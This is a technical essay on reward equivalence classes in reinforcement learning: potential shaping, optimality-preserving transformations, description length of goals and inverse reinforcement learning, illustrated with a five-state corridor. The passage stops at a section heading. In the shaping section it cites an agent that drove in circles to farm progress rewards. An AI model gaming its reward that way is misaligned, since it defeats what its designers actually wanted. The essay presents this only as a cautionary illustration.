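# Reward equivalence classes and the complexity of a goal

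## Why is the length of a reward function not the complexity of a goal?

In reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns from the consequences of its actions, a reward function assigns a number to each move the agent makes. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, so the reward function states its goal. Many different reward functions can state the same goal. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, and subtler changes can turn a one-line rule into a long table of numbers while leaving the best behaviour the same. Reward functions that share the same best behaviour form an equivalence class.

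This surplus is mostly convenient for someone who only wants to train an agent, but it makes a goal harder to measure. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a system has a goal, in the sense that matters, when a short description of a goal explains its behaviour. Applying that test requires knowing how long the goal's description is, and reward functions in the same equivalence class can differ enormously in length.

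### Rewards and policies

The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function R(s, a, s') for moving from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

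The discount rate γ sets how much future rewards count. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, its return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Some tasks end in a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more rewards.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the assumption behind this set-up the reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, all that we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The chapter advises designers to reward what they want achieved and never the means, so a chess program should get a point for winning and nothing for taking pieces. It also gives, in different places, two reward functions for the same goal of escaping from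 a maze. One gives −1 for every step before the exit, and the other gives +1 at the exit and 0 before it. With a discount rate below 1, both favour the quickest way out.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the description length of x in a general-purpose programming language, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Most strings have no description much shorter than the string. There are fewer than 2^m descriptions shorter than m bits, so among strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than the string.

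The choice of language has a limited effect on K. Suppose x has a short program in Java. A LISP programmer can write a translator from Java into LISP and append the Java program, which gives a LISP program for x as long as the translator and the Java program combined. The translator has the same length whatever x is, so the two values of K differ by at most a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the same theorem for LISP and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but ceases to matter for long enough strings. For short strings the constant matters a good deal, and Grünwald and Vitányi regard a bare statement such as K(a) = b as not very meaningful. K is also uncomputable. A program can keep finding shorter descriptions of x, but in general nobody can tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest.

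### Goals as compression

The link between bits and goals owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form black bars with a few smudges, a shorter message is enough, such as "ten rows, each alternating ten black dots and ten white, with the following exceptions". Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He applies this to beliefs and desires too. He argues that treating a person as a rational agent who wants things (the "intentional stance") picks out a pattern in behaviour, and that the stance is justified by how well it predicts what the person does.

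Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has concluded that the intentional stance, which treats a system as pursuing a goal, is worth taking only where it gives a shorter description of the system's behavior. Without some such condition, everything would have a goal, because any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. That reward function only restates the policy and doesn't explain it.

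*Goals and short descriptions*, a forum post from 2020, restates the condition as a comparison between the length of a reward function and the length of a lookup table, which lists an action for every observation. A lookup table generally needs about as many bits as there are observations, since most tables are incompressible. By comparison, an agent might be trained to leave a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and the same small penalty everywhere else. Writing down this reward requires only a procedure that recognises the exit, and the same procedure works for a larger maze. The short reward can replace the long table as a description of the agent, which the post counts as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. The post contrasts this with a reward that gives many different values to the states of the maze with no recognisable pattern. Such a reward is about as long as a lookup table, so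 the post concludes that no goal gives a short description of the agent.

An objective can be simple even when the means of achieving it are complicated. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whom The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport but can predict that they will arrive there.

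*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a reward function that the system more or less maximises, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which description the observed behaviour favours. A falling stone is classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are of similar length. For the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, the device description is a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. In the most general version of the scheme, a description of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's credence before any evidence comes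 in.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sparsity as a stand-in for brevity because it is easier to compute. A reward function is sparse if it is close to zero almost everywhere. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it is to arise as a near-optimal policy for sparse rewards than from a less demanding method, such as picking a policy at random. They mention a prior that favours simple rewards as an alternative.

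A short description is not enough to give an agent a goal. One example in the discussion under *Goals and short descriptions* is an agent that always takes the same action. Its description is very short, but the reply concedes that it has no goal in the ordinary sense, mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking that action if circumstances turn against it. Another commenter imagines a chess program with a billion-byte network, 50,000 bytes of training code and a 100-byte routine that recognises checkmate, and asks which figure is the complexity of the agent. Under Kolmogorov's definition, the network's complexity is no more than about 50,000 bytes, since a program can run the whole training first and the definition ignores running time. Both examples concern the complexity of the policy. The complexity of the reward raises a separate problem, which appears in a very small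 environment.

### Two rewards for one corridor

A corridor has five states, numbered 0 to 4. In states 0 to 3 the agent can go left or right, and every move succeeds, except that going left from 0 leaves it at 0. Entering state 4 ends the episode. The discount rate is 0.9.

The natural way to tell an agent to reach the end is to pay 1 for entering state 4 and nothing for any other move. Call this the sparse reward. One can build another reward from it by potential shaping: choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. With the potential (3, 1, 4, 2, 0), the move from 1 to 2 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The full list is:

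| Move | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | −2.1 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | −1 |

The shaped reward is hard to read as a statement of what somebody wants. At state 3 it gives 1.6 for backing away from the exit and −1 for going through it. Going through is still the better choice. It ends the episode, so its total is −1. Backing away gives 1.6 but puts the agent in state 2, where the best continuation is to go right twice, which is worth −2.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.1. The total for backing away is therefore 1.6 + 0.9 × (−3.1) = −1.19, which is 0.19 worse than going through. Under the sparse reward, going through is worth 1 and backing away is worth 0.81, so the margin is also 0.19.

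The other states work out the same way, and "always go right" is the only optimal policy under either reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives the general result that the shaping terms cancel along a path, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. From state 0, always going right returns 0.729 under the sparse reward and −2.271 under the shaped one, a difference of exactly 3.

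A crude way to count the bits in each reward is to list only its non-zero entries. There are eight possible moves, so 3 bits identify an entry's move, and 8 bits are enough for its value to one decimal place. (This ignores the few bits needed to record the number of entries.) The sparse reward has one entry and takes 11 bits, while the shaped reward has eight and takes 88.

The general scheme of Orseau and colleagues weights a hypothesis of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ, so that gap in length would give the sparse reward 2^77 times the initial weight of the shaped one, a factor of more than 10^23. No observation could change that ratio, because their model of an agent depends only on which actions are optimal, and the two rewards make the same actions optimal in every state. The problem did not arise in their experiments, which allowed four goals, each with a reward of 1 for reaching one coloured balloon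 and 0 everywhere else.

The difference in length may be an artifact of the crude code. A code that lists all eight values in a fixed order uses 64 bits for either reward. The crude code needs 88 bits for a reward of −1 for every move, which also makes "always go right" the only optimal policy, although one short line of a program would produce it. Kolmogorov complexity avoids these oddities, but the corridor is so short that the additive constant by which programming languages differ could be much larger than the difference between 11 and 88 bits.

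A longer corridor removes that doubt. With 1,024 states before the exit, there are 2,048 moves, so naming one takes 11 bits and the sparse reward takes 19. Suppose the shaped reward uses a potential drawn at random for each state from the whole numbers 1 to 8, with the exit kept at 0. Writing down this potential takes 3 bits per state, or 3,072 bits in all. Anyone who has the shaped reward can recover the potential by starting at the exit and working backwards one move at a time. A program for the shaped reward therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the potential, and by the counting argument, fewer than one potential in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. So nearly all these shaped rewards need around 3,000 bits or more in any language, give or take a constant that does not depend on the corridor's length.

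A lookup table for the same agent takes one bit per state, or 1,024 bits in total. (In the five-state corridor it takes 4 bits, less than either reward, because the environment is too small for compression to help.) The sparse reward is much shorter than the table, so by the standard of *Goals and short descriptions* the agent has a goal. The shaped reward is about three times as long as the table and shows no pattern, which matches the post's description of an agent without a goal, even though the agent is the same and walks to the right in both cases.

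*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that behavioural measures of goal-directedness depend on unstated assumptions in the formal definitions of goals and agents. It contrasts winning a tennis match with winning it within a margin, or in less than n minutes. Those are different goals, and some matches would require different play depending on which one the player had. The two corridor rewards never require different behaviour, so it is hard to see what it would mean for the agent to have one as its goal rather than the other.

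So far there are two candidates for the complexity of the goal of the agent in the five-state corridor, 11 bits and 88 bits, though possibly neither is correct. The reason to prefer the smaller figure is that a simple goal need not be described in a complicated way. But using it means searching a whole class of rewards for the shortest one. It also assumes that everyone agrees on which rewards belong to the class, and that the shortest one describes a goal at all.

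## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged?

Potential shaping gave the corridor a reward that looks nothing like the original but has the same best policy. A short proof shows that shaping always preserves both the best policy and the ranking of all policies. Other changes also preserve the best policy, and some go much further than shaping. How much the reward can change depends on whether behaviour means only the best policy or the ranking of all policies, and whether it concerns one environment or many.

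### Why potential shaping works

Suppose an agent moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the reward for the first move, γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) to the reward for the next, and so on. The return discounts each reward by one more factor of γ than the one before, so shaping adds this to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T moves, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same. This holds for any transition probabilities.

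The cancellation works from any state, not just the first. Let a policy's expected return from state s be V(s), and its expected return if it takes action a first be Q(s, a). Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that shaping lowers both by Φ(s), whatever the policy. So a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is equally close to optimal afterwards.

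Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. If Φ has the same value k in every state, the shaping term is γk − k for every move, so adding c is the same as shaping with the constant potential k = −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10. This assumes a task that never ends, but the corridor does end, which matters later.

Klassen's lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea of shaping to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 built up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simpler steps. Designers of learning agents do something similar when they add rewards for progress, but these rewards can lead to unwanted behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around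 its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) attributed some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential function.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cure works even when every move around a loop earns a positive shaping reward. In the corridor, a potential of −10 in states 0 to 3 and 0 at the exit adds 1 to every ordinary move, so an agent that wanders forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in shaping rewards. The same potential adds 10 to the final move, so an agent that leaves at once also collects 10. Looping therefore earns no more shaping reward here than any other behaviour does.

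A version of the theorem usually credited to Ng and colleagues (1999) is much older. Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied ways to turn a decision process into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus's result was similar to the 1999 one, though he called it the transformation method. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse.

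### When shaping is the only safe addition

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if adding a term F(s, a, s') never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the original reward and transition probabilities, then F must be a potential shaping term. Without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other term can lead to a suboptimal policy.

That proof allows any action to lead from any state to any other, but a designer can usually rule out some of these transitions. Someone building a robot for a grid of rooms, for example, knows that it won't teleport across the building, even if they don't know where the walls are. This leaves fewer environments in which F could fail, so more terms might be safe.

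*Calculus on MDPs* shows that, with discounting and bounded rewards, potential shaping is still the only safe addition in many cases. The paper starts from a list of the moves that might be possible and requires only that the list has "distinguishing actions". This means that if the agent might go from s to s' and might also go from s to s'', there must be some environment, consistent with what the designer knows, in which one action can lead to s' and a different action can lead to s''.

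The proof begins with a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. If F is safe, every policy must still be optimal when F is the whole reward. F therefore cannot depend on the action, because otherwise two actions leading to the same state would earn different amounts and one would be suboptimal. Because transition probabilities can differ between actions, they can be chosen so that the agent can follow either of any two endless paths from the same state with certainty. Both paths must then have the same return, or following one of them would be suboptimal. The return under F therefore depends only on the starting state s and can be written G(s). The first move earns F(s, a, s') and the rest of the path earns γG(s'), so F(s, a, s') = G(s) − γG(s'), which is the shaping term for the potential Φ = −G.

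The corridor has distinguishing actions, since left and right lead to different states everywhere. So even a designer who knows the corridor perfectly can add only potential shaping if the addition must leave behaviour unchanged for every reward.

*Calculus on MDPs* also proves that a term preserves the optimal policies whenever it is added to any reward if and only if it always preserves the whole ranking of policies. This equivalence fails when the change only has to suit one particular reward, which is the case that matters for measuring the complexity of a given agent's goal.

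### Scaling, redistribution and new values

Positive scaling multiplies a reward by a constant c greater than 0. This multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies does not change in any environment.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. This requires an action with a random outcome. Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery at state 3, so that going right reaches the exit with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Under the sparse reward, going right from state 3 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A reward of 0 for reaching the exit and 4 for slipping has the same expectation, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent will behave the same way under either reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts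 and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, and also counts any change to the reward for an impossible move as S'-redistribution. For example, adding a reward of a million for jumping from state 0 straight to the exit would not change behaviour, because no policy can make that jump.

Optimality-preserving transformations are much freer. Begin with a reward R₁ and note which actions are optimal in each state. Then choose any number ψ(s) for each state. A new reward R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if, for every state s and action a,

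E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was optimal under R₁. (E stands for the average over the possible next states s'.) The condition makes ψ the optimal value function of the new reward: the old optimal actions achieve ψ(s), and all other actions fall short. By how much they fall short is open, and it can differ from one action to the next.

These changes define three classes of rewards around any given reward, each contained in the next.

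| Class | Changes it allows | What its members share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping class | Potential shaping and positive scaling | The ranking of all policies, for any transition probabilities |
| Ordering class | The same, and S'-redistribution | The ranking of all policies in the given environment |
| Optimal-policy class | Any optimality-preserving transformation | The set of optimal policies in the given environment |

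It is easy to check that each listed change preserves what is given in the last column, but harder to show that the lower two rows include every change that does. For the ordering class, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two rewards rank all policies the same way in an environment, then some combination of shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the optimal-policy class. Both proofs are for environments with finitely many states and actions.

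The nesting follows from the definitions. The ordering class allows shaping and scaling, among other changes, and two rewards that rank all policies the same way have the same optimal policies. The optimal-policy class is larger because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank all the others differently. Skalse and colleagues argue that these lower ranks matter in practice because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. A reward that is equivalent only at the top may therefore lead an imperfect learner to a worse policy.

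### The classes in the corridor

The corridor's own optimal value function is an especially useful potential. Under the sparse reward, the best policy earns 0.729 from state 0, 0.81 from state 1, 0.9 from state 2 and 1 from state 3, and the exit has value 0. With these values as the potential, the reward for going right from state 1 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the reward for going left becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539. Every other right move also gives 0, and left moves from states 0, 2 and 3 give −0.0729, −0.171 and −0.19.

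These numbers are the advantage function, Q(s, a) − V(s), where both terms refer to the optimal policy. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state, in expected future reward. Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so the difference doesn't change, as *Reward Shaping* observes. The reward with the potential (3, 1, 4, 2, 0) therefore has the same advantage function as the sparse reward, which explains why the margin at state 3 was 0.19 under both. S'-redistribution doesn't change the advantage function either, and scaling multiplies all of it by the same constant. So two rewards in the same ordering class must have proportional advantage functions, which gives a quick way to show that two rewards are in different classes.

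The next table applies the test to two other rewards that make "always go right" the only optimal policy. It lists the advantage of going left. The advantage of going right is 0 throughout.

| State | Sparse reward | −1 for every move | −1 for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0729 | −0.6561 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.1539 | −1.3851 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.171 | −1.539 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −1.71 | −1 |

The figures for "−1 for every move" are nine times those for the sparse reward. The textbook uses both rewards to tell an agent to leave a maze, and in the corridor they are in the same shaping class. Multiplying the sparse reward by 9 and shaping it with a potential of 10 in states 0 to 3 and 0 at the exit gives the other reward. A move that doesn't reach the exit then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last move earns 9 − 10 = −1.

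The reward "−1 for going left" lies outside the ordering class because its advantages are all equal, while those of the sparse reward are not. It does belong to the optimal-policy class, with ψ = 0 in every state.

The two rewards rank imperfect agents differently. For example, two agents start at state 0 and go right everywhere except at one state, where they toss a coin before each move to choose between left and right. One agent tosses at state 0 and the other at state 3. Under the sparse reward, the expected return is about 0.663 for tossing at state 0 and 0.613 for tossing at state 3. Tossing at state 3 is worse because a wrong turn there wastes two moves, one to go left and one to return, while bumping into the wall at state 0 wastes only one. Under "−1 for going left", the expected return is about −0.909 for tossing at state 0 and −0.613 for tossing at state 3. Tossing at state 3 is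 now better because the penalties come later and discounting shrinks them.

The classes can also be compared by counting the free choices in building a member. A reward for the corridor is a list of eight numbers, one for each possible move. A member of the sparse reward's optimal-policy class can have any value of ψ in each of the states 0 to 3, which fixes the four rewards for going right, and any positive penalty for going left in each state. With eight free choices for eight numbers, the class fills a solid region of the space of all rewards. The shaping class has only five free choices, because the four values of ψ are still free but the penalties must keep the proportions in the sparse column of the table, leaving only their common scale to choose. The ordering class also has five, because every move in the corridor has only one possible outcome and S'-redistribution can only alter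 the rewards for impossible moves.

The optimal-policy class allows more rewards, which makes it harder to read a goal off a reward. "−1 for going left" is hardly a goal, because it only restates the policy as a penalty, much like the reward of 1 for each prescribed action that made everything look goal-directed. Every optimal-policy class contains a reward of this sort, because ψ = 0 and a penalty of 1 for each non-optimal action always satisfy the condition.

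### What survives a change of environment

Rewards in the same class may stop being equivalent when the environment changes. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the agent can reach every state, changing the distribution of starting states does not affect whether two rewards rank policies the same way or have the same optimal policies.

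Changing the transition probabilities has a greater effect. Suppose the corridor gains a shortcut, so that going left from state 0 leads straight to the exit. The sparse reward gives 1 for entering the exit, so going left is worth 1. Going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the best continuation from state 1 is to turn back and take the shortcut. Under the reward shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0), the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −2, and going right is worth 0.81 − 3 = −2.19. The agent should take the shortcut under both rewards, by the same margin of 0.19. Under "−1 for going left", the agent should ignore the shortcut and walk the whole length of the corridor.

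*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) relies on this robustness when it treats all rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent across different environments. S'-redistribution lacks this robustness. On the slippery floor, a reward of −1 for getting out and 8 for slipping also has an expected value of 0.8, so it is equivalent to the sparse reward there. If the floor dries and the agent never slips, getting out earns only −1, and the best policy is to stay inside forever. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, S'-redistribution under the old ones can give an action any expected reward under the new ones.

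Two rewards can rank policies alike under all transition probabilities without belonging to the same shaping class. Skalse and Abate give an example in their 2022 paper. One reward gives 1 if action a₁ keeps the agent in state s₁ and 0.5 if it takes the agent from s₁ to s₂. The other swaps the two numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. No combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. Yet under either reward, the agent does best by taking a₁ in s₁ as early and as often as possible (if the action can lead to s₁ or s₂ at all), so the ranking is the same whatever the probabilities.

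Shaping also depends on the discount rate, since γ appears in the formula. Suppose an agent that discounts at 0.5 receives the corridor's shaped reward, which was built for γ = 0.9. At state 3, going out is still worth −1, but shuttling between states 3 and 2 earns 1.6, −2.2, 1.6, −2.2 and so on, which at the new rate adds up to about 0.67. The best policy at state 3 is now to move back to state 2. The sparse reward, by contrast, favours going right at any discount rate between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate note that, in general, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal if only one transition has a non-zero reward. Scaling is the only change to a reward that leaves behaviour the same however the environment is altered.

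### Endings

The shaping proof discarded the term γ^TΦ(s_T) because it tends to 0 as the number of moves T grows. When an episode ends after a few moves, the term remains, and the policy may influence when the episode ends and in which state. The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 at every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each shaping term adds the potential of the state the agent enters, and the next term subtracts it. No term follows the last move, so the final state's potential would otherwise stay in the return.

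Adding a constant b to every move in the corridor can change the ranking of policies, because pure shaping needs a potential that is 0 at the exit, and a constant potential is 0 there only if it is 0 everywhere. The shift is equivalent to multiplying the sparse reward by 1 − 9b and then shaping it with a potential of −10b in states 0 to 3 and 0 at the exit. If b is below 1/9, the multiplier is positive and the ranking stays the same. At b = 1/9 all policies are equally good. Above 1/9 the ranking reverses, and the agent does best by never leaving. A bonus of 1 for every move, which is harmless in an endless task, therefore reverses the ranking here.

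The same thing can happen by accident. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training is very commonly split into episodes of limited length, which may end in a state with any potential. If each episode is a single move from state 3, the corridor's shaped reward gives 1.6 for backing away and −1 for going out, so the agent does better by backing away. Changing the environment so that an ordinary state becomes terminal causes the same problem. This slightly qualifies the claim that shaping survives any change in the dynamics. If the episode also ended on entering state 0, an agent at state 1 could collect 1.7 under the shaped reward and keep it, while the sparse reward would give it nothing for that move.

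The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012. The shaping term then uses the next state's potential at the next time step, and the sum cancels as before. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result.

### Equivalent rewards and a learner's progress

All of these results compare finished policies. An agent that is still learning can behave quite differently under two equivalent rewards, which is why people use shaping.

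*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for many learners, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Q-values are running estimates of the return from each action in each state, and many algorithms keep them in a table and correct an entry slightly after every move. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, both learners make the same corrections, so their estimates for each action in state s always differ by Φ(s). Most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between a state's estimates, so the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities.

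Learners that end up behaving the same way can have different preferences early in training, as a single step in the corridor shows. Suppose a learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and moves each estimate halfway towards its new target. At state 3, it goes right and leaves the corridor. Under the sparse reward, its estimate for going right rises from 0 to 0.5, so it now prefers right to left. Under the shaped reward with the potential (3, 1, 4, 2, 0), the same move earns −1 and the estimate falls to −0.5, so it now prefers left. A learner with the sparse reward and initial estimates of 2 at state 3, where Φ is 2, would also lower its estimate for going right by 0.5, to 1.5, and prefer left. With enough experience of every move, all of these learners will settle on going right, but an observer who watched them after one step would conclude that they had different goals.

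A good potential speeds up learning. Klassen notes that learning is easy when the potential equals the optimal value function, because the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is then 0. In the corridor, an agent with that reward doesn't need to look ahead, since the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. The optimal values are unknown until the task is solved, but an estimate may be good enough. For a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

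A poorly chosen potential can slow learning, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to find a goal region. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. Since shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimates, a poorly chosen potential can cause the same exponential slowdown.

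## How much of a reward can behaviour reveal?

An observer who wants to measure an agent's goal usually has only a record of what the agent did, not its reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward from that record. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman raised an early version of the problem in 1964, when he asked whether an optimal controller's actions determine the costs it minimises. Economists worked on the problem in the 1970s to infer people's preferences from their choices.

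Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* why copying behaviour isn't always enough. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people change how they decide when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to past decisions can fail after a new law or tax. Someone who knows what people want can work out how they will respond. This requires a reward that is correct or close to it, and a reward can fit past behaviour without being either.

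### The all-zero reward

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for every move fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Choosing the fitting reward with the shortest description would therefore be useless, since the zero reward's description is about as short as possible and it would be chosen for every agent.

The rewards that make a given policy optimal do not form an equivalence class, because sharing an optimal policy is not a transitive relation. In the corridor, the sparse reward and the zero reward both make "always go right" optimal, and the zero reward and "−1 for going right" both make "always go left" optimal. But the sparse reward and "−1 for going right" have no optimal policy in common.

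The rewards that fit "always go right" are the sparse reward's optimal-policy class plus its boundary. Each reward in the class gives a positive penalty for going left in every state. On the boundary, the penalty is zero in some states, so the agent has no reason to prefer right there. The zero reward is the boundary point where the penalty is zero in every state.

Skalse and colleagues exclude the boundary by assuming that an optimal agent takes every optimal action with some positive probability. An agent with the zero reward would then sometimes go left, so an agent that never goes left must have another reward. They admit that this assumption is demanding, but even if it is wrong, the inferred reward still won't make a bad action optimal. They also assume that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Without this second assumption, an agent could in principle encode its whole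 reward function in the decimal places of a single probability.

### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward R and returns whatever the observer would see given unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data, so no learning method can tell them apart. The function therefore divides all rewards into groups, and a sensible learner ends up with a reward from the true reward's group, though which one depends on the learner.

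An observer doesn't need to identify the exact reward if every reward consistent with the data gives the same result for what they want to compute. For example, all rewards in an optimal-policy class have the same optimal policy, so someone who only wants to compute that policy for the same environment can use any of them. But the length of a reward's description varies enormously within the class, so behaviour alone cannot determine it.

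The framework can also rank data sources. If one kind of data can be computed from another, it reveals no more about the reward than the other does. Q-values (the expected return from each action in each state) reveal everything about the reward except S'-redistribution, so anything computed from them, including every kind of policy discussed below, can't reveal S'-redistribution either.

### Perfect agents and noisy agents

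Under the assumptions above, a perfect agent's policy determines the reward up to an optimality-preserving transformation. Someone who observes the policy "always go right" therefore learns only that the reward is in the sparse reward's optimal-policy class, which also contains "−1 for going left".

The observer learns even less from the agent's actual path. If the agent always starts at state 2, it never visits states 0 and 1, so the rewards there only have to be low enough that the agent wouldn't turn back to collect them. If the moves from states 2 and 3 have their sparse rewards, the best return from state 1 can be anything below 1.

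Agents that sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their reward than agents that always act optimally. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage function and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With the sparse reward and β = 10, such an agent goes left 33% of the time at state 0, 18% at state 1, 15% at state 2 and 13% at state 3. With "−1 for going left" it would go left equally often in every state, so an observer can tell the two rewards apart by counting how often the agent goes left in each state.

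We can also calculate the advantage of going left over going right from the policy, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and dividing by β. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which are exactly the changes that do not affect the advantage function.

This result omits scaling because it assumes the observer knows β. Doubling the reward and halving β gives the same behaviour. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that behaviour cannot separate the reward's scale from the noise level, and fix the noise level by convention. An observer who doesn't know β can therefore narrow the reward down to its ordering class, but no further.

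The same theorem covers maximum-entropy agents, which maximise the expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A maximum-entropy agent accounts for its own future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. With the sparse reward and β = 10, the maximum-entropy agent goes left 43%, 31%, 23% and 18% of the time at states 0 to 3.

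These guarantees depend on the observer having the right model of the agent. An observer who mistook the maximum-entropy agent for a Boltzmann-rational one would calculate advantages for going left of −0.030, −0.082, −0.120 and −0.150. The true ones are −0.073, −0.154, −0.171 and −0.190. The two lists are not proportional, so the observer would infer a reward in the wrong ordering class, and more data would only make them more confident in it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrators rarely fit either model.

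### Asking for comparisons

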